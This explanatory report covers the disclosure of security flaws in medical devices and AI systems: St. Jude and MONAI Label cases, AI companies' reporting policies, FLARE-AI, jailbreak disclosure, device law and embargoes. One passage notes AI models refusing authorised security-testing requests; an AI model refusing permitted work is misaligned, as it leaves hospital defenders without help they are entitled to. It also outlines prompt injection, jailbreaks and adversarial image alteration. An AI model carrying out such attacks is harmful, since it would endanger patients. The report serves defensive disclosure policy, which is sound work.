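| Medtronic defibrillator, 2008 | Research paper | Details needed to repeat the attack | None announced with the paper | None |
| Medtronic insulin pumps, 2011 | Conference talk | The maker's name, for three weeks | Recall after almost eight years | None confirmed |
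| Animas insulin pump, 2016 | Joint announcement | No major finding | Protective advice about six months after the report | None |
| St. Jude heart devices, 2016 | Short seller's report | Technical details | Transmitter update after 137 days; pacemaker update after a year | None |
| Mobileye camera, 2020 | McAfee's report, over four months after it told the companies | No major finding | None planned for older cars | None |
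| MONAI Label, 2026 | Maintainers' advisory and Amazon's report | The universities' names | Installable fix 73 days after Amazon found the attack | At least one server taken over |
| Hospital software, 2026 | Launch of a Google model | The product, its vendor and the flaw | Not stated | None reported |

The times in the table start from different events, so they aren't a ranking of the companies. The Animas figure is measured from a private report, the St. Jude figures from publication and the MONAI Label figure from the discovery of an attack. The remedies also differ. Advice to switch off a radio link can be sent in a letter, while new pacemaker firmware requires testing, approval and a clinic visit for each patient.

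### How often disclosure works

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because they aren't a random sample. Journalists write about lawsuits, falling share prices and new kinds of attack. A manufacturer that fixes a reported flaw and publishes a short advisory attracts much less attention, and one that persuades a researcher to keep quiet may leave no public record. The known cases therefore omit many of the best and worst outcomes.

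"No known harm" is also weaker evidence than it sounds that no attack has occurred. In October 2016, St. Jude recalled some of its defibrillators because lithium deposits could drain their batteries early. If an attacker had drained one of those batteries, a doctor could reasonably have blamed the manufacturing fault. An implant can't help distinguish the two causes if it keeps no record of who has connected to it.

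It is even harder to know what would have happened if the researchers had acted differently. Without Muddy Waters' report, St. Jude might have left its pacemakers unchanged for years. It might also have fixed them just as quickly after a call from the FDA, which in December 2016, during the dispute, finished its guidance on security flaws in devices already on sale. Abbott's takeover could have changed the company's priorities too. These events all happened within a few months, so the timing of the update isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

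Radcliffe's coordinated report got a much better response than his public talk, but the method of disclosure may not explain the difference. The two disclosures involved similar products from different manufacturers, and by 2016 the industry had had five years to get used to security researchers. Medtronic might have responded badly to a report through CERT/CC too.

It is particularly hard to tell when an embargo has worked. If nobody attacks a device before the patch arrives, secrecy may have protected the patients, or there may have been no attackers. Investigators know that an attacker knew about the MONAI Label flaw only because the attacker forgot to set a password.

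Single cases are more useful for testing claims that something never happens or can't be done. The pacemaker update showed that a flaw in an implant can be fixed without surgery, and the Animas letters showed that a manufacturer can give patients a way to protect themselves before it has a patch. To learn how often manufacturers do either, researchers would need the records of every report that a manufacturer or coordinator received over several years, including those that led to no action.

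## Measurements of reporting channels, legal protection and embargoes

Such records are mostly private, but outsiders can check whether a company has a public channel for reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public channel for security reports, not even an email address, at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI in their policies.

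### Which flaws AI companies accept

The companies came from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, in categories that include AI models, apps and development tools. Model providers did best, with only 8% having no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science platforms. Makers of medical devices work under different rules, so the 36% figure is a poor guide to them. The figure is more relevant to a hospital tool built from other companies' software, because a flaw in the tool may come from a supplier that is hard to contact.

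A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. The code editor Cursor had such a policy, and its developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Only seven companies ruled out AI reports altogether. Another 115 had a reporting channel but no rules about AI, so a researcher has to send the report to find out whether it is in scope.

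Piao and colleagues also counted how often companies listed particular AI flaws as in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (the model makes something up) | 1 | 6 |

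The numbers are small because few policies go into this much detail. Adversarial examples came up only five times in the policies, although they appeared in about 39% of the healthcare papers that Chang and colleagues collected. Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that broke a familiar security rule, such as by giving access to another customer's data, or that threatened the companies' own property, as model extraction does.

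Eight companies excluded flaws with no demonstrated impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for the model. Five accepted only problems they could reproduce consistently, and two said they couldn't fix the problem directly. Google excluded jailbreaks partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This reasoning holds when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude to them, but not for a prompt injection hidden in a referral letter, which could hurt a patient who never used the chatbot.

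### Why a wrong answer may not count as a flaw

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) follows CERT/CC in defining a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. A stranger who reads patients' files clearly violates a hospital's policy, but it is less obvious what policy an AI tool's failure to spot a tumour violates.

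Cattell and Ghosh sort security reports about AI into problems with the surrounding software, failures of the model's design, and errors, such as a single missed tumour. The MONAI Label flaw was a software problem, and the usual disclosure procedure suited it. An adversarial example exploits a design failure, which developers can't correct by improving their data and often treat as low priority.

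A deliberately caused error can go unhandled because the security team may see it as a limitation of the model, while the people who deal with accuracy may see it as one mistake within the expected error rate. Cattell and Ghosh warn that a company could reject a valid report by saying that its system was performing normally, a claim outsiders may be unable to check.

One proposal is for developers to describe a model's purpose in a model card, a short document published with the model, so that people can check reported flaws against that purpose. Medical devices already come with a statement of their intended use. If a manufacturer says its scan reader finds 95% of collapsed lungs, and researchers cut this to 40% by altering the images in ways no radiologist would notice, the researchers have good grounds for reporting a flaw. But the manufacturer could reply that it promised nothing about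 altered images. A more useful statement would list the kinds of alteration the tool should withstand.

CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes conversations with AI developers in which it wasn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability meant. For an AI that reads medical scans, it could mean retraining the model, restricting who can edit images, or sending suspicious scans to a radiologist first. The researcher and the manufacturer should agree on this early, because an embargo that lasts until the flaw is "fixed" might otherwise never end.

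### What a report should contain

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, calls for better protection for outside researchers and better flaw reporting and coordination. Longpre and Appel (2025) announced it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop. Participants there called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and infrastructure for sharing findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

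Some of the same researchers have since built FLARE-AI, a free online tool for writing and sending such reports. Their paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compares 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI companies, security coordinators and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients wanted to know whether a reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, because this affects which reports they handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

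FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the answers determine which questions come next. The third asks about child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material can be illegal, even as evidence, so the form directs people to the proper authorities instead. A short report needs six answers, and a detailed one can have up to 30.

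Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a report needs more than the model's name. The same model may run in several versions and reach users through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A report on the invented chest X-ray tool might include the following.

| What to include | Example |
|---|---|
| Product, version and setting | Version 4.2, connected to a test copy of a hospital's image archive |
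| What goes wrong | The tool misses a collapsed lung after tiny changes to the X-ray |
| What the attacker needs | Permission to edit archived images, and 5,000 queries per image |
| How often it works | The tool misses 83 of 100 altered X-rays, and 4 of the same 100 unaltered ones |
| Evidence | Both sets of images and the settings needed to repeat the test |
| Possible harm | A radiologist sees an urgent X-ray hours late |
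| Who else may be affected | The archive's maker, and makers of similar tools |
| Temporary protection | Limit who can edit images, and stop relying on the tool to set the order of the queue |
| Publication plans | The researchers have submitted a paper and hope to publish in August |

The comparison with unaltered X-rays addresses the objection that every model makes mistakes, because it shows how many more the model makes when the images are altered. A hospital can use the row on temporary protection to act before anyone has agreed on a permanent fix.

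### Who should receive it

A reporter can download the finished FLARE-AI report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list. The tool suggests recipients based on the report's contents, including the developers of affected models, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and incident databases. Reports sent to CERT/CC go into the system it already uses for software flaws. Its experts can then contact other affected companies and issue CVE identifiers, according to Carnegie Mellon University. This coordination is particularly useful when an attack transfers between models.

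It isn't clear yet how much of this works. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 1 July 2026) described the tool as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tested early versions for Longpre and colleagues by reporting flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

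One objection is that a large collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues reply that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally and that reporters decide where to send them. That protects the tool, but a report sent to a dozen organisations could still leak from any of them, since each keeps a copy. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in an implant would do better to report it first to the manufacturer and one coordinator.

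Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that large companies will process the tool's machine-readable reports more easily than small ones, and many makers of medical AI are small. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, but their list includes no hospital or medical-device maker, and the tool doesn't prepare reports in the form that regulators require. CISA, one of the organisations consulted, runs a disclosure programme that covers medical devices, so it could connect the tool to the medical sector.

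### Reporting jailbreaks

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that make their models help with weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must first be admitted to the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has fixed. The companies also judge the severity of each report themselves, usually by criteria they don't publish.

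Some of the evidence comes from researchers' own experience of reporting flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI and received only an automatic reply. One case isn't enough to establish how a company usually behaves, but it resembles the experience of researchers who had to look up individual employees' addresses when reporting coded-message jailbreaks to Anthropic.

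Piao and colleagues include Google among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise it. Both assessments can be right, because Google accepts reports of several kinds of AI flaw but excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. For jailbreaks, it tells people to use the feedback buttons in its products instead, which let users complain about an answer but give no space to explain the method that produced it.

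Barton-Cooper and Gleave want four changes from AI companies:

- Non-disclosure agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and tell governments and other affected companies.
- Companies should publish their criteria for severity, and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert.
- Reporting programmes should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
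- Companies should regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, notify every affected company at once and set a limited embargo. They point out that CERT/CC has done much of this for software since 1988. Anthropic has moved some way towards the first change. Its newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks requires no non-disclosure agreement, and researchers can publish on a date agreed with the company.

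Google's main objection to handling jailbreaks through a disclosure programme is that fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. In tests on medical models, Clusmann and colleagues found that a reminder about medical ethics cut successful attacks on one model by more than half but had no effect on the others. A company that can't fix a jailbreak quickly can still warn customers who use the model in clinics.

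Liability may give companies a less public reason to avoid reports. A company that acknowledges a jailbreak creates a record that an injured person's lawyers could use to show negligence. A clearinghouse would weaken this incentive, because the record would exist whether or not the company replied.

If a researcher jailbreaks a hospital's chatbot and reports it to the developer of the underlying model, a broad non-disclosure agreement may also prevent them from telling the hospital or the company that built the chatbot. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports or tell researchers which model they use.

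### What the law requires of device makers

Makers of medical devices can't ignore security reports as easily as other AI companies can. Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to anyone seeking permission to sell a "cyber device", which roughly means one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Applicants must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities that includes procedures for coordinated disclosure. They must also list the device's software components and provide regular updates. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks, they must provide a fix as soon as possible, without waiting for the next regular update.

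The FDA's 2016 guidance on medical devices already on sale says that a manufacturer should respond within 30 days of learning about a security flaw that poses an uncontrolled risk. In that time, it should tell customers, suggest temporary protection and plan a repair. It should distribute a tested fix within 60 days of learning about the flaw. If the manufacturer meets both deadlines, knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw, and takes part in an information-sharing organisation, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its usual requirement to report the correction.

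These deadlines are an incentive, and a repair may take longer. St. Jude's pacemakers got new firmware a year after Muddy Waters' report, and a rushed update to an implant could be more dangerous than the flaw. The 30-day step doesn't require finished firmware, so it is an easier deadline to meet when a repair is slow.

It is also unclear whether Section 524B, which covers cybersecurity vulnerabilities, applies to adversarial examples. A manufacturer could argue that an adversarial example is an ordinary limitation of its model and therefore falls outside its disclosure plan. Researchers can strengthen their case by describing both the model's wrong answer and the access that makes the attack possible, such as an archive that lets staff alter images unnoticed.

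The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital components and, as Cattell and Ghosh note, requires manufacturers to set up coordinated disclosure. As adopted in 2024, it also requires them, from 11 September 2026, to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated doesn't trigger these deadlines.

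The Act doesn't apply to medical devices covered by the EU's device regulations. Its 24-hour rule could therefore apply to a gaming headset that records brain signals, but it doesn't apply to an implant that records them for a paralysed patient. Under the device regulations, manufacturers must report serious incidents, including some that might have led to death or serious harm. It is less clear whether they must report a flaw that has not yet contributed to an incident.

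A company that is legally required to have a plan may still carry it out badly. CERT/CC finds that many vendors new to security reports react with surprise or denial. Some, including many makers of medical devices, are skilled in safety engineering and regulation but have little experience of what happens once a product is connected to a network.

### Safe harbour for researchers

A researcher who knows where to send a report may still be sued or lose an account. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. A co-author of *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough* wrote in a blog post published by Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, that safe harbour is central to the effort to improve AI reporting.

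A company's safe harbour covers only legal action by that company, so researchers who test a diagnostic tool inside a hospital may also need permission from the hospital, the archive's maker and the company hosting the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to produce harmful answers usually breaks an AI company's terms of use, and that the company's safe harbour may not clearly cover jailbreaks if its security programme excludes them.

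*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills from seven US states, including four that had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large AI developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model.

Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, warns that some AI bills could indirectly hinder their work. These bills would require developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. To show compliance, a developer may refuse any request that looks like hacking, including one from a researcher with written permission to test a hospital's network. The bills concern disasters, generally those with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.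 However, Disclose.io argues that developers will restrict the abilities that could contribute to a disaster, which ordinary security research also uses.

This is a prediction, as Disclose.io acknowledges, and AI companies were refusing such requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law at least distinguishes authorised tests from cyberattacks, which it defines as access without authorisation or beyond what the person was authorised to do. A state could go further by telling developers not to treat authorised tests as misuse.

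For medical devices, model refusals could hinder defenders more than attackers. A criminal can use a model with its safeguards removed, while a hospital's security team may be limited to a commercial service the hospital has approved. If that service refuses to analyse an infusion pump's software, the hospital may learn about a flaw after criminals do.

### Whether embargoes survive AI

Software researchers have often given vendors about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the oss-security mailing list in April, Stanley (2026) asked other open-source developers whether embargoes still made sense. Stanley's projects were getting an apparently endless stream of reports from people using language models. This tempted Stanley to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered this way, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

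Coopersmith (2026) replied that other maintainers seemed to agree, citing the Linux kernel and three programs that run the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. In May 2026, developers of those DNS programs presented *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), which compared their 2025 totals with those for the first few months of 2026.

| Program | CVE identifiers, all of 2025 | CVE identifiers, January to May 2026 | Still to check | Share of reports that were valid |
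|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIND | 8 | 11 | 20 outside reports and 500 internal findings | Under 10% |
| Unbound | 3 | 11 | 40 outside reports | Not stated |
| PowerDNS and dnsdist | 8 | 30 | About 100 | About 5% |

All three had more confirmed flaws in under five months than in all of the previous year, so the tools were finding real problems. But for BIND and PowerDNS, at least nine in ten reports were wrong, and a handful of people had to check them all. ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) puts BIND's workload at more than ten times its historic level. The DNS developers concluded that if one person's language model had found a flaw, another's might too, so they stopped upholding embargoes.

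Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, proposed a rule that security bugs found by AI should be treated as public. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that handling such bugs on a private list is "a waste of time for everybody involved", since people can't see what others have already reported. Greg Kroah-Hartman agreed after seeing large numbers of duplicate reports.

On the same kernel mailing list, Peisach (2026) objected that a flaw anyone could find isn't the same as one everyone knows about, because attackers still have to look for it and an announcement reveals where it is. ROI AI (2026), replying on oss-security, called it careless to push vulnerability reports into public view and claimed success in using language models to collect flaws that engineers had described too openly.

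The two sides disagree more on principle than in practice. The Linux kernel documentation asks people not to publish the code that triggers an AI-found bug, and Kroah-Hartman agrees that this code shouldn't be public. The two sides still disagree about whether a bare description helps attackers more than it helps the people writing the fix. Linux developers can often produce a fix within days, so attackers have little time to use the description. Peisach's argument is stronger for products whose users would have to wait longer for a fix.

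None of these maintainers gives a count of duplicates, so their accounts can't be used to calculate a rediscovery rate. Stanley and Kroah-Hartman also suspect that AI companies feed users' conversations back into their models, which could reveal one person's discovery to another. They offer no evidence that this has happened with a secret flaw, and the duplicates can be explained without it, because two people who run the same model on the same code will often get similar results. A device maker should still avoid pasting details of an unfixed flaw into a service that may train on them.

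Peisach asked whether the kernel's new rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains a finite number of bugs. ISC also expects the flood to pass and plans to review its changes at the end of 2026. That may be optimistic, because developers keep adding code and better models will find flaws that current models miss.

### Devices that take months to update

For other bugs, Linux still lets its developers hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that others can test it and prepare to install it. This period starts once a fix exists, whereas CISA's 45 days start when it first tries to contact the vendor, and the FDA's 30 and 60 days start when the manufacturer learns of the flaw. If an implant took nine months to repair, Linux's method would keep the flaw secret for over nine months, while the CISA and FDA timelines could make it public with most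 of the repair still to do.

Two deadlines would suit such a device better than one. The researcher and the manufacturer could agree on one date for telling patients and hospitals how to protect themselves and a later one for publishing the technical details. They could also agree to bring the second date forward if, for example, there are signs of an attack or someone else reports the same flaw, which would show that rediscovery has already happened. The manufacturer would have to tell the first researcher about the second report, though, and may prefer not to if it wants a long embargo.

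Without waiting for a second report, manufacturers can test whether others could rediscover a flaw. They could give widely available AI tools only what an outsider can obtain, such as the device's phone app or a copy of its firmware, and see whether the tools find the flaw. Including the device's private source code would make rediscovery look easier than it is. If the tools find the flaw, a long embargo is probably unsafe. If they don't, that shows only that those tools missed it that time, so the manufacturer should repeat the test when better models come out.

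Device manufacturers also have a harder time handling the large number of poor reports. The Linux project tells its developers to doubt an AI-generated report if its code for reproducing the bug doesn't work. That is reasonable for free software, which anyone can run. A researcher who finds a suspicious command in a pacemaker's firmware may have no pacemaker to test it on, and shouldn't experiment on a patient's. A manufacturer that ignored every untested report would save time but might discard a report of a real flaw. It could instead ask for the exact place in the code and run the test itself.

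The frequent updates that the DNS developers recommend would be dangerous for some implants. The developers suggest preparing for an update as often as every two weeks. Giving the 465,000 eligible St. Jude pacemakers 26 updates a year would cause more than 360 complete failures, at the rate the FDA published for earlier pacemaker firmware, and would require millions of clinic visits.

Implant makers will therefore have to combine many fixes into each update, and some flaws will go unfixed for longer than they would in other software. Once the update is out, attackers can compare the old and new firmware to find what changed, possibly with an AI model's help. Patients who haven't yet been to the clinic are then at greater risk than before. The manufacturer should have appointments ready when it releases the update, and the researcher should wait until most patients have had theirs before publishing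 the attack code.

Diagnostic software is easier to update than an implant, especially if it runs on the manufacturer's own servers. The slowest step is checking that a retrained model still reads ordinary scans correctly, which takes weeks. During that time, the manufacturer can limit queries or have staff check the results, so researchers have less reason to accept a nine-month embargo for a scan reader than for an implant.
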